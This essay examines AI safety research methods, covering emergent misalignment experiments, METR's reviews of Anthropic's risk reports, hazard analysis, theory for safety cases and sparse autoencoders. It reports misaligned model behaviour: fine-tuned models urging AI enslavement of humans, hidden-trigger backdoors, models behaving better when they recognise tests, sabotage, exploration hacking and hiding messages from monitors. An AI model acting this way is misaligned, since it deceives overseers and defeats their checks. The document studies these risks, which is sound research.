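Emergent misalignment is a better test of what backward chaining might miss, because it was a new scientific finding and the researchers who made it were studying something else. They wanted to know whether a language model can describe habits it has picked up from examples. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models, which means they trained finished models further on narrow sets of examples. Some models learned to make risky economic choices and others to write code with security holes. The models could often describe these habits, although no example had mentioned them. A model trained on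 insecure code, for instance, would report that its code was insecure.

The insecure-code models also behaved strangely on questions that had nothing to do with code. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Emergent Misalignment*. In each of their 6,000 training examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers removed comments and variable names that gave the flaw away, along with examples that openly discussed vulnerabilities. None of the examples was about ethics, politics or the relationship between humans and AI.

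They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and asked it open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice to a user who had only said they were bored. On a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. A second AI model graded the answers, and the researchers left out incoherent ones. They found weaker effects in some other models.

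Four comparisons helped them narrow down the cause:

- **Secure code.** Models trained on safe answers to similar coding requests did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect.
- **A harmless reason.** In another set the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. These models did not show the effect on the main questions, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters.
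- **Jailbroken models.** The researchers trained other models to comply with harmful requests. These gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open-ended questions, but complied with harmful requests much more often than the insecure-code models did. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from simply losing the habit of refusing.
- **A hidden trigger.** Some models learned to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. With the marker, they gave misaligned answers to the main questions about half the time. Without it, the rate was below 0.1%.

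The researchers also checked whether the finding was obvious in hindsight. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real ones very surprising.

Probably no template in use at the time would have prompted this experiment, though one or two would have led researchers close to it. Goemans and colleagues recommended extra training to reveal hidden hacking skills. Someone following that advice might have fine-tuned a model on flawed code, but would then have tested its hacking skills, with no reason to check how it answered questions about humans.

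An alignment argument comes closer to covering this hazard, because it needs a claim that the model will keep behaving well if customers fine-tune it. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the natural test would have been to fine-tune a model and then send it harmful requests. The insecure-code models still refused most of these, so this test would have missed the problem even though the argument contained the right claim.

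The discovery of emergent misalignment does not show that bottom-up research is reliably better at finding unlisted hazards. It is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and nobody counts the side questions that led nowhere. The original project also had no plan for finding it. But the researchers had models with odd training and were free to ask them unrelated questions. A project meant to support one claim would have had less reason to ask those questions. Once the researchers had published, anyone writing a safety argument could add a line about narrow fine-tuning, and interpretability researchers soon began to explain the effect.

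### What METR's reviews found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has been doing roughly the job that Barrett and colleagues recommend for outsiders. Its staff reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at least four times in 2026. The first review covered the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR (2026) had the unredacted report, other non-public material and its own measurements of the model's abilities. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions was very low, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis.

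METR pointed to some minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there were more like them. It also worried that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR's confidence came partly from the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence covers both named and unnamed hazards, but a developer can collect it only after release, and it reveals little about slow or hidden harms.

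In its February report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR objected in its second review, published in May, that the argument had left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of the work, and that this speedup could contribute to the same danger. METR also thought the staff survey Anthropic cited was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

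This possibility had become more pressing by the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was part of a larger assessment of how much AI was accelerating AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

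The October review is the most relevant to undetected harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section that lists the eight pathways. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

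This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. Still, Jurkovic and colleagues identify a serious weakness in arguing that any bad fault would have been noticed. If the methods would miss a higher risk, finding nothing is weak evidence that the risk is absent. If safety depends mainly on models' limited ability, the argument weakens with each more capable model, even if the developer's list of pathways stays the same.

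### Methods for widening the list

Safety engineers can reply that finding hazards is a task with its own methods. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, engineers usually identify hazards first, then assess and control the risks, decide how much risk is acceptable and record all of this. The safety case then reflects what they did. A researcher who starts from a finished template has skipped identifying the hazards.

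One common method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team goes through the drawings of a plant one section at a time and states what should happen in each, such as cooling water flowing to the reactor at a certain rate. The team then applies a fixed set of guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as" and "other than". "No flow" could mean a failed pump or a closed valve, and "as well as" could mean a contaminant in the water. For each plausible deviation, the team records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any further action. The guide words make people consider failures that they would not have brought up themselves.

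System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks at control. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it partly because complex systems can fail without any part breaking. It has four steps:

1. State the losses to prevent and the conditions of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the commands and the feedback.
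3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each of these could happen.

A monitor that can pause an AI agent might fail to pause one that is deleting logs, or might pause one halfway through repairing a live server. It might also act too late, or let the agent resume too soon. The last step is to ask why these failures could happen. For example, the monitor might read only the agent's written reasoning and miss a harmful action that the agent took without writing anything down.

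In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA, a hazard analysis method from engineering, to the scenario in an existing sketch of a control argument for frontier AI. Mylius concluded that the method can identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. So engineers' methods can improve an existing sketch, and each new cause could become a research problem in the usual way.

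Such a method might have found emergent misalignment even if no one on the team had predicted it. A HAZOP team might have described the purpose of fine-tuning as "the model learns to write code like the examples". The guide words "as well as" would then have prompted the team to ask what else the model might learn. In early 2025 they would probably have suggested bad habits in other programming languages, or weaker refusals. Judging by the researchers' survey, few people would have proposed hostility to humans. But the team might sensibly have decided to ask the fine-tuned model a wide range of questions.

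That would very likely have been enough, because at a misalignment rate of 6%, the chance of seeing no bad answer in 100 independent tries is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. For the models with a hidden trigger, the rate without the trigger was below 0.1%, so 100 tries would have had less than a 10% chance of turning up a bad answer. A broad search that takes fairly little effort can find a common problem that nobody predicted, but it will usually miss one that appears only under rare conditions.

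These methods also need a description of how the system is supposed to work. Chemical engineers have drawings in which every pipe has a purpose. AI developers can draw the monitors, permissions and people around a model, so STPA suits control arguments fairly well. But they have no comparable drawing of what happens inside the model, and training can produce behaviour that no designer intended. Analysts can treat the model as a single component that might do the wrong thing, but then they have to guess what that would be. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with two dangers that AI researchers had already named: help with weapons of mass destruction and models that only pretend to be aligned. This is reasonable in an illustration, but it does not test whether the engineers' methods can find new dangers.

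Neither method can certify that a list is complete. Two teams searching independently can make a rough estimate of what is missing, as software engineers have done to estimate how many bugs remain after a code inspection. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's hazards. It may therefore have found about half of all the hazards, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five would still be missing.

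A funder could commission this for an AI system now, and it would turn part of the completeness claim into an ordinary research project. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same hazards. In 2024, for example, two teams of AI safety researchers might have agreed closely on the hazards of fine-tuning and both left out emergent misalignment. At least one team should therefore come from outside the field.

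## Foundational science that current arguments do not request

A developer who had somehow listed every hazard would still have to estimate how likely each one was. That takes a theory of how the system behaves, and nobody has a good one for AI models. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* (Teixeira et al., 2024) compares this to estimating the risk from a nuclear reactor without understanding nuclear physics. Like AISI, Teixeira and colleagues think nobody can yet make a safety case for very advanced AI systems, and they attribute this to the lack of a mature basic science.

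### What physics adds to a reactor's safety case

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the designers of a new reactor to show that core damage, in which the fuel overheats and breaks down, would happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. They have to calculate this rate rather than observe it, because ten years without core damage would provide almost no evidence about a rate that low. An official guide, NUREG/CR-2300, covers the acceptable techniques, assumptions and approximations for each step of the calculation.

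The core of the method is to start from something going wrong and follow it through each safeguard. Here is one such sequence, with invented numbers:

- The plant loses outside electricity once in 20 years, a rate of 0.05 a year.
- The backup generators all fail one time in 500.
- Staff fail to restore power before the fuel overheats one time in ten.

Multiplying 0.05 by 0.002 by 0.1 gives 0.00001, or once in 100,000 years. The designers add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can find and compare the total with the limit.

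They can take the first two numbers from the records of other plants, but the third depends on physics. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat, at 6% or 7% of full power at first and around 1% a few hours later. Physicists can calculate this heat from radioactive decay, so engineers don't need to melt a reactor to work out how long the cooling water will last. If it lasted one hour instead of eight, and staff therefore failed six times in ten, this one sequence would use up 60% of the permitted risk.

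An AI developer could draw the same kind of tree for sabotage, in which the model attempts it, the monitor misses it, and the staff miss it too. But the developer has no good way to estimate the probability of the first step. Suppose a model attempts no sabotage in 10,000 test runs. If real use were exactly like the tests, the true rate of attempts would very probably be below 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 attempts in a million tasks. Real use also differs from the tests, particularly for a model that can recognise a test, and the developer has no equivalent of the decay-heat calculation to predict what the model will do in untested conditions.

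The history of engineering only partly supports the analogy's suggestion that safety depends on a mature theory. People ran steam boilers long before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, and made them much safer through inspections and building standards. Reactor physics was mature by 1979, but operators at Three Mile Island still misinterpreted their instruments, and part of the core melted. However, engineers learned a lot from boilers that exploded. The case for theory is therefore strongest for dangers where the first accident could be a catastrophe, which are the dangers Teixeira and colleagues have in mind.

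Others in the field seem to agree about the gap. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* (2026), a collection of expert views, lists basic science, methodology and unsolved technical problems among the largest obstacles to comprehensive safety cases. It also reports that comprehensive cases for catastrophic risks are unlikely for at least four years.

### Three premises without a theory

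Current safety arguments rely on at least three general claims about trained models that no theory yet secures.

An inability argument relies on the claim that tests reveal everything a model can do, but no one can say how hard testers have to try. Scaling laws are one relevant piece of basic science. They predict a model's average error well from the computing power and data used to train it, but they are much less reliable for predicting when a particular skill will appear. A more useful theory would relate extra training to the abilities it can bring out. A developer might then be able to argue that if a thousand worked examples did not raise the model's score, the ability almost certainly was not there.

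Researchers could also look for the ability inside the model. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work and points to progress in finding simpler circuits that faithfully reproduce what a network does. If researchers ever reached that goal, they would have much less need to infer a model's abilities from its test scores.

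An alignment argument relies on trained behaviour persisting in deployment, and Anthropic treats whether it does as an open question. Standard learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can learn from examples, guarantees roughly that a model will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases like those in training. Cases in deployment may be different, and even if they are not, the guarantee limits only how often the model is wrong. As UK AISI points out, the theory treats errors as scattered at random, while a capable model could choose where to make them. If one task in a thousand offers a real chance to do damage, a model guaranteed to fail on at most one task in a thousand could fail on all of those tasks and still meet the guarantee.

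AISI points to two bodies of theory that might help. Many possible networks fit the same training data, and singular learning theory uses the geometry of the set of possible networks to study which of them training tends to find. AISI hopes researchers could use it to answer questions such as what change in the training data would produce a given change in behaviour. With an answer, researchers might have predicted emergent misalignment, or at least had a reason to look for it.

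The other comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theory. Its researchers study a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on one secret input, and a defender has to recognise that input when it arrives. AISI's list includes ARC's conjecture that some functions can be defended efficiently in this way but not learned efficiently from examples. If this is true, it may be possible to catch a model's rare bad inputs without first understanding the whole model.

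The debate sketch relies on a third premise, that training reaches the equilibrium the theory predicts. A proof that this equilibrium is honest is no help if training does not reach it.

It can easily end up somewhere else, even in a very simple game. Let one player choose a number x and try to make xy small, while the other chooses y and tries to make xy large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Now let both players repeatedly take a small step, of size η, in the direction that helps them:

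x → x − ηy and y → y + ηx

Each step multiplies x² + y² by (1 + η²), so the players spiral away from the equilibrium forever, even though each is trying to improve its own position. Theorists know how to fix this game, for example by having each player look a step ahead. Debate between large neural networks is far more complicated. AISI notes that the usual guarantees of reaching a near-optimum require convexity, which roughly means that the landscape of possible solutions is a single bowl, with no other valleys to get stuck in. Neural networks do not have this property. Exploration hacking makes the problem worse, because a model may deliberately avoid better strategies.

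AISI thinks that ruling out exploration hacking will probably require some understanding of the model's internals, and doubts that interpretability alone will scale far enough. It also suggests an experiment in which researchers freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. But the extra training could miss a better strategy too, so the experiment only partly makes up for the missing theory.

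### Basic research with a safety case as its purpose

Teixeira and colleagues want more of what Donald Stokes called use-inspired basic research, which seeks fundamental understanding with a practical use in view. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes classified research separately by whether it aims at fundamental understanding and whether it aims at practical use. Niels Bohr studied the atom only to understand it and Thomas Edison pursued only useful inventions, but Louis Pasteur wanted both to understand microbes and to stop them from spoiling food and making people ill.

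Teixeira and colleagues add Claude Shannon, whose information theory they trace partly to the wartime need for secure communications, and James Clerk Maxwell, whose work on electromagnetism they say was a response to the need for better transmission cables. The Maxwell example is doubtful. Telegraph engineering was part of the background, but Maxwell was largely trying to put Michael Faraday's ideas about fields into mathematics. People can often find a practical motive for a great discovery afterwards, which makes it hard to tell how much the motive helped.

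Teixeira and colleagues borrow an idea from Peter Galison, a historian of physics who studied how physicists and radio engineers cooperated during the Second World War. The two groups did not share a theory or much vocabulary, but they could work together on a device that each understood in its own way. A future AI safety case could serve the same purpose. An applied researcher would see a list of evidence to collect, a policymaker something to write into law, and a basic researcher a reason to study one question and not another.

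Teixeira and colleagues would give basic researchers more freedom than AISI's method does. They would explain the purpose of the work to a specialist, rather than hand over a self-contained problem, and then let the specialist "follow [their] nose", accepting that some of the work will drift away from any application. They also planned to build on AISI's sketches to find gaps in fundamental knowledge. The proposal's weakness is that it leaves the details of the safety cases for later, so it is hard to say how much guidance researchers would get.

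Their most useful idea for judging backward chaining is that relevant science gets overlooked for two different reasons. It may not be legible, meaning that applied researchers can't see why it matters for safety, or it may not be oriented, meaning that the people doing it don't have safety in mind. In their view, much interpretability research is both legible and oriented.

Researchers in agent foundations study what it means for something to be an agent, have a goal or hold a belief, usually in abstract mathematics. The field is oriented, since its researchers care a great deal about AI risk, but mostly illegible. Someone building a test for next month's model will struggle to find anything to use. Teixeira and colleagues think this work needs translators.

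Computational mechanics developed in physics as a way to find the simplest model that predicts a random process as well as possible. Such a model has to track what the past reveals about the future, which is a helpful way to think about a network that learns to predict the next word. The physicists were not thinking about AI safety, and most AI safety researchers had never heard of computational mechanics until people who knew both fields made the connection. Using science like this takes more than translation, because someone first has to find it and then explain the safety problem to the scientists. Otherwise, their work might only make AI more capable.

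A person writing a safety argument could easily miss both kinds of work, because to ask for a theory they must either have heard of it or be able to describe the gap clearly enough for someone else to recognise it.

### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, doubts Teixeira and colleagues' assumption that a purpose helps basic research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now measure progress on proxy tasks that bear on making advanced AI go well. Ngo replied that asking researchers for a theory of change (an account of how their work will do good) steers them away from important science. Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to give such an account of the biggest breakthroughs in advance. Newton, for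 example, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, and certainly not before inventing it.

This is a stronger objection to backward chaining than the lack of nuclear physics, because backward chaining requires a theory of change for every project. Ngo also put safety cases on a list of work that was "not even aspiring" to solve misalignment, and later explained that such work would mainly be useful by influencing politics. Ngo distinguished this work from engineering-type work on making models more aligned, and from science-type work, which Ngo wanted more of. Two signs of science-type work are that it might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it works, people will know in advance that it works.

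AISI's theoretical work does not fit well on that list, because a proof that debate training reaches an honest equilibrium would be a clear example of knowledge in advance. Ngo's description fits some safety cases better, such as a document that a company writes mainly to reassure a regulator.

In the main reply, Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI, said that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks incremental work can succeed here should generally favour it. He added that Ngo's "engineering" included much that most people would call science. Ngo clarified that he did not think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He thought that unprincipled work might easily do harm as well as good, and that relying on it means relying on luck. Shah accepted that any part of the field might backfire,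 but thought the work as a whole reduced risk substantially.

Ngo and Shah could both be right about history, since most progress can be incremental even if the largest single advances are not. But people remember Newton and Darwin because their curiosity led to discoveries. Using them as evidence for funding curiosity would also require knowing how many equally curious people found nothing, and neither Ngo nor Shah gave a count.

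Wei Dai agreed that curiosity often drives important science, but pointed out that it was also the main driver of AI progress until perhaps the last few years, and so helped to create the risk. Dai therefore hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity. Dai, who published one of the first cryptocurrency designs in 1998, gave early cryptocurrency as an example of a personal interest that might have done more harm than good. Ngo answered that AI researchers in the first decades were trying to understand thought, and that the field put this aside when deep learning brought better scores on measurable tasks. He admitted that this kind of explanation is easy to construct afterwards. He suggested checking whether researchers had avoided deep learning because it explained so little about thought, but had not done so himself.

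Dai's objection seems right as far as it goes, but it also applies to purposeful research. A better theory of how training works might help a developer make a safety case and also help a competitor train a stronger model, whatever the theorist intended.

The DeepMind team conceded more to undirected exploration than Ngo's criticism might suggest. Nanda and colleagues wrote that it might produce the most important insights and that some fraction of the field should do it, though they disagreed among themselves about how much to do. They wanted less of it at the margin because they thought researchers already did too much of it, finding it more fun. To guard against this, they usually stop after about two weeks and consciously decide whether to continue.

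Nanda and colleagues also described a project that would have failed a strict version of their own test. Christina Lu, working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a language model is. The team explored for a month or two without a clear goal. They had no measurable questions until they noticed that the main direction in which the model's activations varied seemed to correspond to being the assistant. They could then test, for example, whether holding the model at the assistant end of this direction would make it harder to talk out of its rules. Nanda and colleagues thought the project might not have succeeded if the team had started with proxy tasks. They added that the same approach may work less well for others, because Lindsey's group has unusually good research taste and early access to new models, which still have plenty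 to discover.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), another response to the DeepMind post, uses the story of Galileo to argue for curiosity. Venetian glassmakers had learned to make lenses for spectacles, and a Dutch spectacle-maker had combined lenses into a spyglass. Galileo improved the spyglass and showed the Venetian Senate that it could pick out distant ships, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, though in Bau's telling he had no practical reason to look there.

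A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious. He had been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time for years, and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added more about Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The corrected story is more helpful because it shows that Galileo's purpose came from an unsettled scientific question, not from a need to spot enemy ships. A naval officer working backwards from that need would have asked for stronger lenses, and might have paid for most of Galileo's telescope, but would have had no reason to ask about the moons of Jupiter.

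### When a sketch leads to basic science

UK AISI's list of open problems is the best evidence that backward chaining can lead to basic science. AISI wants "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. Trying to build a safety argument from such proofs raises questions that have little to do with any particular model.

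One foundational question is how to define honesty. Debate rewards correct answers, but an honest system can be wrong because it lacks information. AISI would like a formal definition, partly because a debate protocol that aimed only for honesty might need weaker assumptions and fewer resources. A good definition would probably have to include what it means for a model to believe something, which is close to a question agent foundations researchers were already asking.

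Another AISI problem is "unexploitable search". When someone asks an AI for a program, many programs would be acceptable. If the model has 20 free choices between two equally good options, there are 2²⁰ acceptable programs, or about a million. A misaligned model could pick one that will be easy to attack later, or use the 20 choices to pass a hidden message to another AI. Checking that the program works would not reveal this. AISI wants an algorithm that makes the model choose randomly among the acceptable answers, and asks theorists to define the right kind of randomness.

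AISI also wants debate to work even when judges are systematically wrong about some things. Its researchers suggest assuming that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions. The protocol would then check whether an adversary could change the final answer by choosing which questions those are and, if so, report uncertainty. This assumption is weaker than assuming that human errors are unbiased, and it gives complexity theorists a definite problem to study.

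So backward chaining does have a place for foundational science. These problems may also remain useful if the sketch fails. The reader who thought AISI's list was missing a category did not expect debate to work, but was glad that so many of the problems would matter anyway. A member of the AISI team agreed that it was important for the problems to matter even if debate fails.

However, the theory on this list comes partly from choices that AISI made before writing the sketch. It sought mathematical guarantees because it believed that experiments on current models might be too weak and full formal verification too hard. It focused on honesty partly because honesty is relatively easy to define precisely. Building an argument from theorems naturally reveals which theorems are missing, whereas the cyber template, which grew out of existing hacking exercises, mostly led to questions about how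 to measure things better. Both groups had to deal with models that hide their abilities. Goemans and colleagues could treat this as a remote worry for the models of 2024, but the debate sketch was about a future model that people could not reliably test, so the same worry led to learning theory.

Backward chaining therefore seems most likely to produce foundational work when the argument is about systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can settle a premise by testing. It also helps if the premise is a general claim about learning or computation and someone on the team knows a field in which to restate it. If no such field exists, the writer of the sketch may leave a gap in the argument and hope someone fills it later. The writer may instead fill the gap with whatever test is available, and then the missing theory never gets onto the research agenda.

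The method has a much weaker record of starting new lines of theory. AISI took some of its problems directly from ARC. Statisticians had worked on singular learning theory for years before anyone wanted it for a safety case. A safety case sketch gave that theory a use and a more precise question to answer, and a sketch can probably do the same for computational mechanics. But statisticians and physicists started both fields for other reasons.

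## Dictionary learning: where it came from and how it works

Dictionary learning also began outside AI safety. The vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why the brain's first visual area has so many cells that respond to an edge at one angle in one place. In 1996 they cut photographs of natural scenes into small patches and used a computer to find a set of basic patterns, a few of which could be added together to reproduce any patch. They gave the computer no information about edges or brains, but most of the patterns it found were short edges at various angles, much like the ones those cells respond to.

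The set of patterns is called a dictionary, and a description that uses only a few of them is called a sparse code. A patch of 12 by 12 pixels is a list of 144 numbers, so 144 suitably different patterns are enough to build any patch. In 1997 Olshausen and Field argued for using more patterns than this minimum, because each patch needs fewer patterns when there are more to choose from.

Other researchers applied the idea to language. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions several groups that used sparse coding to find meaningful directions in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and two others applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer language model.

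### Why single neurons are hard to read

When a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. In many layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to understand the layer is to find out what makes each neuron active. This works for some neurons, such as those in the image model InceptionV1 that respond only to curves. But by the mid-2010s researchers had noticed that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When that last neuron is active, an observer can't tell which of the four the model is processing.

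*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered the explanation that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations. Such a direction, called a feature, need not line up with any one neuron. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network could therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons, as long as it still works with some interference between them.

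Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on tiny networks with artificial data, where they had chosen the features themselves. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These results show that superposition can happen, at least in very small networks, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far they would generalise to real ones.

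### Three concepts in two dimensions

An even smaller example shows why it matters that features are usually absent. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but the network needs three concepts, A, B and C. It can point them 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. We can read a concept back by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction (multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results) and then applying ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

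If only A is active, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with A, B and C are 2, −1 and −1. The two −1s are interference, which ReLU sets to 0 because they are negative, leaving the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0.

If A and B are both active at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B each appear at half their true strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as for an input that contains none of them.

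How often this goes wrong depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each one is active on 30% of inputs, independently of the others, then about a third of the inputs that contain any of them contain at least two. If each is active on 1% of inputs, the share falls to about one in a hundred. Many concepts are much rarer than that in ordinary text. Very few words refer to Martin Luther King, for example. A network that stores rare concepts in superposition can therefore represent many more of them and rarely makes errors as a result.

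### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

In the example we knew the three directions. In a real model researchers have to learn them from the activations, and they mostly do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that they train separately from the language model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text. For every token (a word or a piece of one), save the activation x at one chosen layer. The language model itself does not change.
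2. Feed x to the encoder, which computes a much longer list, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). Each number in z is the strength of one candidate feature.
3. Feed z to the decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of the active features' directions plus a constant.
4. Adjust both matrices and the constants to make the loss smaller, and repeat with more activations.

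The loss is

||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and its rebuilt copy. The second adds up the strengths in z and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ leads to fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Olshausen and Field's formula for photographs had the same two parts, an error and a penalty for using many patterns.

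The 120-degree example shows why the penalty is necessary. The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. The strengths 2, 0, 0 therefore rebuild the activation (2, 0) perfectly, but so do 3, 1, 1 and 12, 10, 10. An SAE trained only for accuracy would not favor any of them. The penalty adds 2λ, 5λ and 32λ to their respective losses, so training favors the first, which is the sparsest.

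But the penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths. For a single feature of true strength 2, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the SAE's estimate would be 1.9. The SAE could also lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by making every number in z tiny and every direction in the decoder very long. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions or including it in the penalty.

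The top-k variant drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) traces this design to a 2014 paper by Makhzani and Frey and describes it as common in recent work. The design removes the pressure to underestimate strengths and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly. But the simplest version allows the same k features for a comma as for a word that carries a complicated idea.

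A more thorough method could also have solved the case where the dot products gave the wrong strengths. Of all the non-negative strengths that rebuild (0.5, 0.87) exactly, the true ones (1, 1 and 0) have the smallest total, so a search for the smallest total would find them. Olshausen and Field ran roughly this kind of search for every patch. An SAE only estimates the strengths in a single pass through the encoder.

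Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods and chose a weaker one, partly because it could handle 8 billion activations. They also worried that stronger methods might recover features that are present in the activations but that the language model itself can't use.

### How researchers label features

An SAE produces directions, called features, without labeling them. To label a feature, researchers look for what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common. An SAE can have thousands or millions of features, so they need a language model to do this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. They gave GPT-4 five passages that strongly activated a feature and prompted it to describe the feature. They then gave only the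 description to GPT-3.5, which predicted how active the feature would be on each token of ten other passages, half of them random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The first five features in one of the dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. A feature for the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55. The one that scored −0.11 was labeled "actions performed by a subject or object", which is so vague that predictions from it were slightly worse than guessing. On average, the features still scored higher than neurons or directions from older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers.

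Researchers can also test a label by changing the feature and watching what the model does. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active on apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". Adding or subtracting a feature's direction to change behaviour is called steering.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Elhage and colleagues had suggested building models without superposition, or using sparse coding to untangle ordinary models after training. Bricken and colleagues, from the same group at Anthropic, spent a lot of time on the first idea. They trained models without superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

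They explained this with a model that has one neuron, either on or off, and predicts the next word in four equally likely situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model's average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on in two, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces this error, so it favours the neuron that mixes two situations.

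Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on SAEs in December 2022. Bricken and colleagues credit them with focusing on this approach while the Anthropic team was still considering several. Cunningham and colleagues built on the report and applied SAEs to two small open models. Some of them didn't have the backing of a large laboratory, but they didn't need it because a training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

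Bricken and colleagues' paper followed in October 2023. They studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One team member scored how interpretable the features and neurons were without knowing which were which. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The typical feature scored 12, while the typical neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it stood for. They also ran the method on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. Apart from features for single tokens, they could make little sense of the resulting features, so the structure they had found in the original model was not just a property of the text.

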